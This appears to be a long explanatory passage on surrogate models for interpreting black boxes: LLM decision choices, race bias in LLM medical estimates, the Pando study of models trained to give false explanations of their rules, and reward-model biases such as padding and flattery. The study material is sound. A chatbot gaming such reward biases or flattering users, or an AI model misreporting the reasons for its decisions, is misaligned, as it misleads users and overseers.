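A doctor could question the asthma rule because every patient's record had an entry for asthma. A language model's input is text, which has no fixed list of features for a tree to split on. A tree can split on whether a word appears, but people phrase the same request in many ways, and "shoot" has different meanings in a photography guide and a threat. The analyst therefore has to choose the features before fitting a surrogate.

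One way to give texts features is to write the prompts from a short list of attributes, so that each prompt is a record in sentence form. The other is to take existing texts and have people or another model label them with concepts, such as "asks how to make a weapon" or "has a friendly tone". A program can count some features directly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and counts paragraphs by their line breaks. Once the texts have features, the analyst can fit a weighted sum, a tree or a set of rules, as for any other black box. But the surrogate can only use features on the list, and if the model follows a rule about anything else, the only sign may be that the surrogate matches the model poorly.

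### Choices between two options

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted surrogates to language models' choices between two options. In one set of problems the options were drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other sets concerned public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most. They used 400 problems per set for fitting and 100 for testing. They wrote each problem in four versions that varied the order of the options and attributes, and asked each version three times.

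Their surrogate is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here p is the chance that the model chooses option A, d_f is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute f, and β_f is the attribute's weight. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety and one level worse on durability, so the contributions are +1.2, −1.8 and −0.5. With β₀ at zero, the log-odds are −1.1, so the model should choose A about 25% of the time. The surrogate therefore predicts B, and safety is the "driver", the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. If the model chooses B but gives durability as its reason, the surrogate's prediction is correct but its driver differs from the stated reason.

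Across four families of models, each in two settings, the surrogates predicted 80.4% of choices on the test problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted every attribute equally. A model's responses to two versions of the same problem agreed only 73% of the time, so a rule with one answer per problem could match at most about 85% of responses. The attribute that the model named was the one that drove the surrogate's prediction in 61.0% of cases.

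A mismatch could mean that the surrogate was wrong about the driver. Some mismatches were near-ties. The named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time when the top two contributions were closest, but 11% of the time when they were furthest apart. Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches by removing either the driver or the named attribute from the prompt. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named attribute. An analyst looking for faults should therefore trust the surrogate over the model's stated reason, but neither is reliable for a single decision.

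Freedman and Toni also fitted two more flexible surrogates. One gives separate weights to one-level and two-level differences, and the other looks up past choices for each combination of differences. All three surrogates predicted 80.4–80.6% of choices, but any two of them gave the same driver in only 93–96% of cases. Surrogates with nearly equal accuracy therefore gave different reasons for roughly one decision in 20, even in prompts with only four attributes.

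### Medical estimates

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used the same approach to look for a particular fault. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation from 2009 also raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, an adjustment that medical experts have since rejected. Han and colleagues invented 20,000 patients, put each record into words, and asked three language models for an estimate. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one:

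$$\log \mathrm{eGFR}=\log\mu+\beta_1\log\min\!\Big(\tfrac{S}{\alpha},1\Big)+\beta_2\log\max\!\Big(\tfrac{S}{\alpha},1\Big)+\mathrm{age}\cdot\log\gamma+\log\delta\,[\text{female}]+\log\varepsilon\,[\text{Black}]$$

S is creatinine, α is a fixed reference level for each sex, and ε is the factor by which the estimate changes if the patient is Black. The fitted ε was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With Claude's factor, an estimate of 55 for a white patient would be 67 for an otherwise identical Black patient. Doctors usually treat a lasting value below 60 as chronic kidney disease, so the Black patient could miss a diagnosis. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

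This is stronger evidence than real records would provide, because the patients are invented and Han and colleagues drew race independently of the other items. So ε can't be a proxy for age or creatinine the way inhalers were for asthma, and it estimates how the answer would change if only the race in the prompt changed.

A second experiment, on the risk of heart disease, used 20 risk factors. A high waist-to-hip ratio is an established risk factor, but its weight was nine times larger for Claude than for GPT-4 and slightly negative, though not significantly so, for Gemini. On records from 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, the GPT-4 surrogate ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard formula (0.736 against 0.726, where 0.5 is chance). This comparison measures the surrogate's accuracy, not its fidelity to GPT-4. In the kidney experiment, the language models' answers clustered around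 particular values while the surrogates' answers varied smoothly, so the surrogates failed to reproduce at least that pattern.

### Recovering planted rules

The true rule in GPT-4 is unknown, so nobody can say for certain whether a surrogate has found it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) avoided this problem by training known rules into models. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, each to follow a random decision tree. The inputs had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each tree used between one and four of them. A third of the models also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation that named other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

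An investigator then saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, and sometimes the output of one extra tool. The investigator was itself a language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of answers that the rule predicted correctly:

| Method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
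| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees, examples only | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the most useful tools were gradients, which measure how much a small change in each field would move the answer, and relevance patching, which scores the fields in a related way. Circuit tracing, which uses transcoders like those in replacement models, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching's scores depended mainly on whether a field was in the planted rule. The scores from some weaker tools depended more on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

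The last row is the most interesting for someone building surrogates. A program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. Without using a language model or any access to internals, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when explanations were false. However, the search relied on knowing that the rule was a decision tree, which an analyst studying an ordinary language model would not know.

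Every method did badly on the largest trees. On models without explanations, relevance patching's accuracy fell from 96.6% with one field to 60.8% with four. A tree that tests four fields on every path has 16 leaves, and if examples are equally likely to reach each leaf, ten random examples will miss about eight of them. *Pando* therefore shows how much internal access helps when queries are scarce, and is weaker evidence about a surrogate fitted to thousands of chosen queries.

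### Labelling ordinary text

Controlled prompts are of little use for studying how a model handles the requests people really send. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fitted rules to two language models that judge whether a request is harmful. For each request, another language model proposes concepts that support either verdict. LIME, the local surrogate method, finds the words that most affected the verdict, and a third model discards any concept that those words don't support. In one case, where one judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, the explanation was that the question mentioned cutting off heads, despite the context of cooking. Finally, the method merges similar concepts until a short set of rules covers all the requests.

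The rules matched one judge, Granite Guardian, on 71–98% of requests, depending on the dataset. The highest match was on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a single rule that labels every request harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous, the rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of requests and the other judge, LlamaGuard, on 60%.

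Gajcin and colleagues also gave 18 of their co-workers a set of rules and asked them to predict a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest requests. Those given the concept rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those given rules about single words and 50% for a coin toss. Accuracy may have been low partly because the rules matched the judge's verdicts poorly on that dataset, but Gajcin and colleagues also say that people struggled to understand the rules.

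Labelling adds errors of its own. If a rule depends on three concepts, and the labeller independently gets each one right 90% of the time, all three labels are right in 73% of cases. The analyst should have people check a sample of the labels, because a surrogate can look unfaithful when only its labels are wrong.

### When the black box is the objective

Developers can't write down everything that makes a chatbot's answer good. They collect pairs of responses, record which one people prefer, and train a reward model r so that

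$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where x is the prompt and σ turns log-odds into a probability. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is now the objective, and it is usually a neural network that nobody can read.

An analyst can fit a weighted sum to the difference in reward between two responses, using labelled concepts as features. Suppose the fitted weights are 2.0 for a correct answer, 0.4 for every extra 100 words and 0.5 for a friendly tone. A friendly wrong answer that is 400 words longer than a blunt correct one then scores 0.1 more. A developer who sees these weights before training the chatbot can expect it to write longer answers, because adding words is easier than being right more often. The weights describe the responses used for fitting, and training may produce responses unlike them,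 so, as with policies, the analyst should collect responses from the partly trained chatbot and refit the surrogate.

Real reward models have preferences like these. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist despite earlier attempts to fix them. It also found preferences for the style of particular language models. Other biases are harder to guess. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B can favour redundant spacing and made-up content.

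An analyst with access to a reward model's internals can push its internal state in the direction of a concept and see how the score changes. *reward-lens* (2026) did this with a Skywork reward model. A one-unit push towards agreement raised the reward by 1.00, towards verbosity by 0.91 and towards helpfulness by 0.85. Pushes towards confidence and towards hedging, which are nearly opposites, also raised the reward, by 0.77 and 0.71. The six directions in the study probably share something, such as a general impression of quality, so the differences between them are weak evidence of separate preferences, or that the model values agreement above helpfulness.

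### RewardExplainer

In *RewardExplainer* (September 2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. Given a prompt and two responses, this explainer lists behaviours that might account for the difference in score. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the behaviour matters, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower it. The researchers then trained the explainer to favour behaviours that had passed both tests over those that hadn't.

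They tested it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. For FsfairX, 48% of the behaviours one explainer listed passed both tests, compared with 32% before the extra training and 36% for GPT-4o. In 92% of cases, the explanations correctly indicated which response FsfairX preferred. As with other surrogates, they were much better at predicting the preference than at identifying what would change it.

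He and colleagues also combined explanations from many pairs into general descriptions. RM-Mistral-7B favoured direct answers and step-by-step instructions, which most users would want. It also favoured friendly, validating phrasing, which can encourage a chatbot to flatter its users. From 50 pairs, they identified six behaviours that could raise the score without improving the answer:

- padding the answer
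- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's details
- bringing in related topics
- using more forceful wording
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

To repair the reward models, they took pairs with a known human preference and rewrote the rejected response to include one of these behaviours. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other response. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge answers:

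| Reward model | Training data | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none added | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | ordinary | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | targeted | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | none added | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | ordinary | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | targeted | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | none added | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
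| Skywork-V2 1.7B | ordinary | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | targeted | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The targeted data always did better than ordinary data on the first two tests, but ordinary data alone produced 60–71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. Skywork, the strongest model at the start, hardly changed. The repair also had little effect on scores for RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions, where FsfairX gained 3.8 points, RM-Mistral-7B gained 1.0, and Skywork lost 2.4.

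These benchmarks test the reward model directly, so a developer would still need to train a chatbot with the repaired reward model and check whether its answers improved or it just learned another shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time leads training to exploit other biases instead.

### From preferences to principles

Researchers have also fitted readable approximations to preference data. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does the reverse and infers principles from recorded preferences. A language model proposes principles that could explain each preference, and the method groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests the remaining principles on the data and discards those that do badly. Fidelity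 here is how often a language model that follows the final list reproduces the original preferences. The human raters are the black box, as in Hoffman's study of clinicians.

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) objected that a principle drawn from a single pair of responses is often unrepresentative, and that these weak principles can crowd out better ones. It therefore first groups the pairs by how their two responses differ.

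Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, turned extracted rules into part of a new objective. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 reason about why one response was better in 256 pairs, extracted rules from its reasoning, and merged duplicates. A smaller language model then checks each new response against K rules, and the total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}}=\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i+\beta+r_\theta-\text{penalty}$$

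where s_i is 1 if the response satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise, α and β set the scale, and r_θ is the score from an ordinary reward model. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. A chatbot trained this way beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons adjusted for length, against 16.8% for the best alternative that Wang and Xiong tried. Over two passes through the data, its performance held up, while that of two of the three alternatives declined.

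The gain depended on more than the rules. Wang and Xiong also rescaled the rule score and told the checker to accept only concise responses. When they left out the rescaling, or both additions, the win rate fell to 14.5–16.5%, no better than the alternatives. The formula also still includes the black-box score r_θ, so a developer who reads the rules sees only part of the objective.

### Building a readable reward model

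Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, made the whole reward pass through concepts that people can name:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

Each c_k scores the response on one concept, such as correctness, safety or verbosity, and w_k is the weight of that concept for the prompt x. A language model based on GPT-4o supplied the concept labels. Labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues requested the labels they expected to reduce the reward model's uncertainty most. The concept scores became accurate faster than with random requests, but the reward model predicted preferences about equally well either way.

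*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a much larger set of features that the model learns for itself. There are too many to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o describes them.

A concept-based reward model computes its reward as a weighted sum of concept scores, so the sum describes the reward exactly. A developer who doesn't want to reward verbosity can remove that term by setting its weight to zero. But neural networks produce the weights and the concept scores, and both can hide a bias. If the labeller tended to rate long answers as more helpful, the reward would still favour length through the helpfulness score. The weights also change with the prompt, so a developer can't approve them once for all prompts. A surrogate of an existing reward model may miss some of that model's preferences, but the developer can fit one without retraining anything.

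### Preferences the data never captured

Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot to advise patients, using preference data from raters who read and compare answers. Nobody records whether patients manage to follow the advice, so the data don't include this information.

With a surrogate of the reward model, the analyst can look for this gap by testing pairs of answers that the raters never saw. The analyst might write 200 pairs that recommend equally effective treatments, one with a single daily tablet and the other with five, and keep length and tone the same. If the two treatments earn nearly the same reward on average, training will favour whichever one the chatbot can describe at greater length or in a warmer tone. A clear difference would mean that the reward model had a preference about the number of tablets that the raters did not express. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*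 (2026) identifies one possible source of such a preference, the language model from which developers build the reward model.

Principles extracted from the raters' choices would probably not include one about following advice, and a doctor reading the list might notice the omission. However, the language model that writes the principles could add a sensible one from its own training, such as "consider the patient's daily life". If few pairs in the data involve that principle, a test of agreement can hardly show whether the raters used it, and the doctor may wrongly believe that the preference data cover following advice.

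The omission is easiest to see in a concept-based reward model, because none of its ten concepts concerns whether a patient can follow the advice. The hospital could add an eleventh and have people label it. But training on the old preferences would give the new concept a small or arbitrary weight, so the doctors would have to choose the weight themselves or collect new comparisons from people who know which advice patients follow.

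## Deciding what a surrogate may be used for

Suppose the hospital has a tree that matches its readmission network on 97% of patients. An analyst could search the tree for faults to investigate. A manager could cite it to certify that the network has no faults. A nurse could read out the tree's rule when a patient asks why the network rated them high risk. Or the hospital could replace the network with the tree. A tree good enough for one of these uses may be unfit for another, because each depends on a different claim.

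### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Someone looking for a fault needs only one lead that turns out to be true. Suppose a doctor objects to three rules in the tree, and the analyst tests all three on the network. If two came from the simplification and the network does follow the third, the hospital has spent an afternoon on two false leads and found a fault that its accuracy tests had missed. Errors in the tree's other rules don't affect that result.

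A certificate has to cover every patient. Take a model that decides which pneumonia patients to send home, and suppose a manager wants to certify that it never rates a patient with asthma as low risk. The surrogate tree never does so. Whenever the model f breaks the rule, it therefore disagrees with the tree, so if the tree's fidelity is F,

$$\Pr[f\text{ breaks the rule}]\le 1-F$$

If a tree follows the rule and matches the model on 97% of patients, the model could still break the rule for up to 3% of patients, enough to include everyone with asthma. To lower that limit to 0.01%, the tree would have to match the model on 99.99% of patients, and the analyst would need about 30,000 test records without a mismatch to be 95% confident that it does. But if the model itself never breaks the rule on those 30,000 records, the manager can draw the same conclusion without a tree.

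We can certify only that a model lacks a fault someone has described precisely. For some properties, a formal certificate can provide stronger evidence than a sample of inputs. Vidal and Ferry survey methods that can produce such certificates by solving an optimisation problem over all possible inputs. These problems are often NP-hard, but solvers for one important class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

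A certificate for the tree doesn't apply to the network unless the tree is an exact copy. VIPER's Pong tree had a fault that the original network lacked, and the reverse can also happen.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, since people could use the surrogate alone, and that any other surrogate is wrong about some cases. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can't trust the explanations or, Rudin adds, the black box itself. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should train a readable model from the start.

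A perfect copy removes the need to study the original only if someone can read the copy. The exact copy of the vote among 21 small trees has 705,432 leaves, which is too many to read. Where a copy is both perfect and short, Rudin is right and the hospital should switch to it. But the hospital may have to fit the surrogate to discover that such a copy exists.

Rudin also points out that even when a model is too long to read, its individual decisions can have short explanations. A lender's model might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred combinations of conditions applies, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts. Each rejected applicant needs to see only the combination that applied to them, which is an exact reason for the refusal. This helps the applicant, but someone searching the model for faults would still have to read all the combinations.

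The other half of the dilemma assumes that a surrogate has to be right everywhere, but a surrogate used to find faults does not. One of Rudin's own examples supports this. A neural network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

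An analyst can also identify at least some of the wrong explanations. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) reply to Rudin that one can measure whether a surrogate is "faithful enough" for a particular purpose. Before using the surrogate to explain a decision, an analyst can check that it gives the same answer as the black box in that case. If the two models agree on 90% of patients, the analyst would withhold the explanation for the other 10%.

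This reply doesn't cover surrogates that give the right answer for the wrong reason, which is where Rudin's criticism is strongest. The example involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race, because race had an effect in the model even after it accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't fit a curved effect of age, so the race term may have absorbed the part of that effect the model missed.

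Anyone able to run COMPAS could have investigated further by changing the items in a record one at a time. ProPublica could not, because the company that owns COMPAS keeps it secret. A surrogate is therefore useful for finding faults only if the analyst can run the black box. An analyst who has only a file of old scores cannot confirm a suspicion raised by one of the surrogate's rules. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would be more accurate for most of them.

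Rudin also objects that people who have a black box and a surrogate must troubleshoot two models. A hospital has no reason to take on that extra work if a readable model would do the job equally well.

### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin thinks the loss is often close to nothing when the data are tables of meaningful items, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched for the best short rule list on data from Broward County, Florida, and found one that predicts arrest within two years for three groups:

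- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. A short list also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three items.

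In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models led the team to correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

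These results are old, and they come from a researcher who builds readable models, but later evidence on tabular data mostly supports them. Vidal and Ferry wrote in 2026 that when several models perform almost identically, as they often do, people can choose a more transparent one without losing accuracy. The loan models that Rudin and colleagues compared in 2024 fit this description. The intensive care rules that experts revised are a mixed case, because they beat the original forest on F1 but gave later warnings.

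The loss can be much larger for text. Wood-Doughty and colleagues copied a neural network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. There are 8,922 codes, and the surrogate is a separate weighted sum of words for each. They compared both models, and a linear model trained directly on the true codes, with the codes that people had assigned:

| Measure | Neural network | Surrogate | Linear model trained on true codes |
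|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, averaged over codes | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.596 |
| F1, pooled over codes | 0.536 | 0.326 | 0.278 |
| Correct among the eight highest-ranked codes | 70.1% | 48.3% | 54.7% |

A billing clerk needs the right codes for each patient, and the hospital would lose accuracy on that task by switching to the surrogate. Of the eight codes each model ranks highest for a patient, the network gets between five and six right and the surrogate about four. The two models have almost the same AUC, but AUC here measures how well a model ranks patients for one code at a time. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suspect that part of the gap in correct codes arises because they fitted each code separately, without putting the outputs on a common scale, so a better surrogate might close some of it.

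When a surrogate replaces the original model, what matters is its accuracy on true outcomes, not its fidelity to the original. The hospital should also train a readable model directly on those outcomes, since either method may produce the more accurate model. It can then compare the better candidate with the network on the same patients. Suppose the better candidate is a tree and, among 5,000 patients, only the network is right for 120 and only the tree is right for 90. The tree is then 0.6 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 1.2 points. The hospital can then decide whether a rule that its doctors can read and correct is worth that loss of accuracy.

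Replacing the network with a readable model leaves the objective incomplete. The readable pneumonia models learned the asthma rule too. But in a readable model, the rule the doctor objects to is the one that determines the decision, so editing it changes what happens to patients.

Building an interpretable model takes more skill and computing time than training a black box, and companies that sell secret models have little reason to try. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

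### Sending easy cases to a simple model

A hospital doesn't have to choose one model for everyone. In a hybrid, a simple model decides the cases it handles well and passes the rest to the black box. If S is the set of cases that the simple model g decides,

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}g(x)&x\in S\\ f(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the accuracy lost by using h instead of f is the share of cases in S times the accuracy gap between f and g within S. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* describes a hybrid of this kind, with a language model as f.

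The leaves of the hospital's tree are a natural way to divide the patients. In these invented figures, accuracy means agreement with what really happened:

| Patients | Share | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent stay, more than 5 medicines | 24% | 78% | 77% | tree |
| Recent stay, 5 medicines or fewer | 16% | 80% | 79% | tree |
| No recent stay, 80 or under | 51% | 88% | 88% | tree |
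| No recent stay, over 80 | 9% | 74% | 66% | network |

Using the tree for everyone would lower accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The hybrid lowers it by 0.4 points, and 91% of patients get a decision from a rule that someone can show them in full. The rule is the actual reason for those decisions, so nobody has to check how well it approximates another model.

The remaining 9% of patients, who in this example are all over 80, still get black-box decisions. A hospital might struggle to defend giving exact reasons to everyone except its oldest patients. A leaf can also do well on average but badly on a rare group, so the analyst should compare the two models within each diagnosis before deciding which of the tree's leaves to use.

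### Reasons for the person affected

A person who has been refused something usually wants to know what counted against them, whether it was true, and what they could change. A surrogate that is accurate on average across all applicants doesn't help this person if it is wrong about their case. In some cases the law also sets a standard for the explanation.

In 2018 Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her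 suggested very good credit. The court held that someone subject to a decision of this kind has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its main purpose is to let people give their view and contest the decision. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step. The company also can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining the decision.

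Both requirements are relevant to surrogates, although the judgment does not mention surrogates. The requirement to be concise allows some simplification, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out reasons that are true of the surrogate and false of the model that made the decision. The explanation the customer received resembled one from a bad surrogate, because the method described to her came with a result that contradicted the real one. At 97% fidelity, a lender that gave applicants its surrogate's rule would give three in every hundred an explanation that contradicted their real result, unless it first checked that the two models agreed.

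The Court of Justice of the European Union also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This explanation needs no surrogate, because the lender can change the record and run f again, which gives an exact answer for that applicant. A surrogate can still help by suggesting which items in the record to change.

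Rudin doubts that such answers are enough for high-stakes decisions. One applicant might find it easier to pay off €1,000 of debt and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant. Offering several alternatives would help, provided the lender has run f on each.

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't settle the matter in advance with a general exclusion for trade secrets. A court may therefore ask a company that offers only a surrogate to show the original model.

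In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the implementing regulation, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every factor that was a principal reason for the rejection. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

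The commentary leaves lenders free to choose how they select the reasons, as long as the results are substantially similar to those of two methods it describes. One of these compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. A neural network has no points for separate factors, so a lender might fit an additive surrogate and use its points. Invented figures for one applicant show how that can go wrong:

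| Factor | Shortfall in the surrogate's points | Rise in f's score with an average value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 2 |
| Recent applications for credit | 5 | 21 |

The surrogate's two main reasons are missed payments and a short credit history. But the black box hardly responds to the length of this applicant's history and responds strongly to the recent applications. People with short histories may tend to apply for credit often, in which case the surrogate could use either factor and fit almost equally well. A notice based on the surrogate would cite the short history, which barely affected the decision, and omit the recent applications, which did affect it. The last column comes from running f on the applicant's own record with one item changed, and a lender should make that check before sending the notice.

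In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB warned lenders that explanations fitted after the fact only approximate a model. It said lenders still had to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. The agency withdrew this guidance on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

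The circular's withdrawal removed the warning but left the act, the regulation and the commentary in place. A lender may still use an approximation to pick its reasons, but the reasons still have to be accurate. The lender can't know whether they are without some validation, so the circular's practical advice remains sound.

State law is changing too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a new Colorado law will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the company x.AI delays it. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. The state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier version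 of the bill lists a plain-language description of the tool's role, due within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and a right to ask for human review. A surrogate might help staff write such a description, but the description would also have to cover what people did with the tool's output, which no surrogate of the tool can show.

### Uses, checks and claims

| Use | Checks | Claim that may then be made |
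|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Test every suspicious rule on f | "The network treats these patients this way" |
| Certifying that a fault is absent | Describe the fault precisely, then test or formally verify f itself; a surrogate is not enough | "The network did not show this fault in 30,000 tests on patients like these", or a formal proof within stated limits |
| Giving a person reasons | Confirm that f and g agree on this person; change each item in the record and run f again, looking also for items that g omits | "These items counted most in your result, and this change would have altered it" |
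| Replacing the original | Measure accuracy on true outcomes, overall and by group; have an expert read every rule | "This tree makes the decision, and on patients like these it is about as accurate as the network" |
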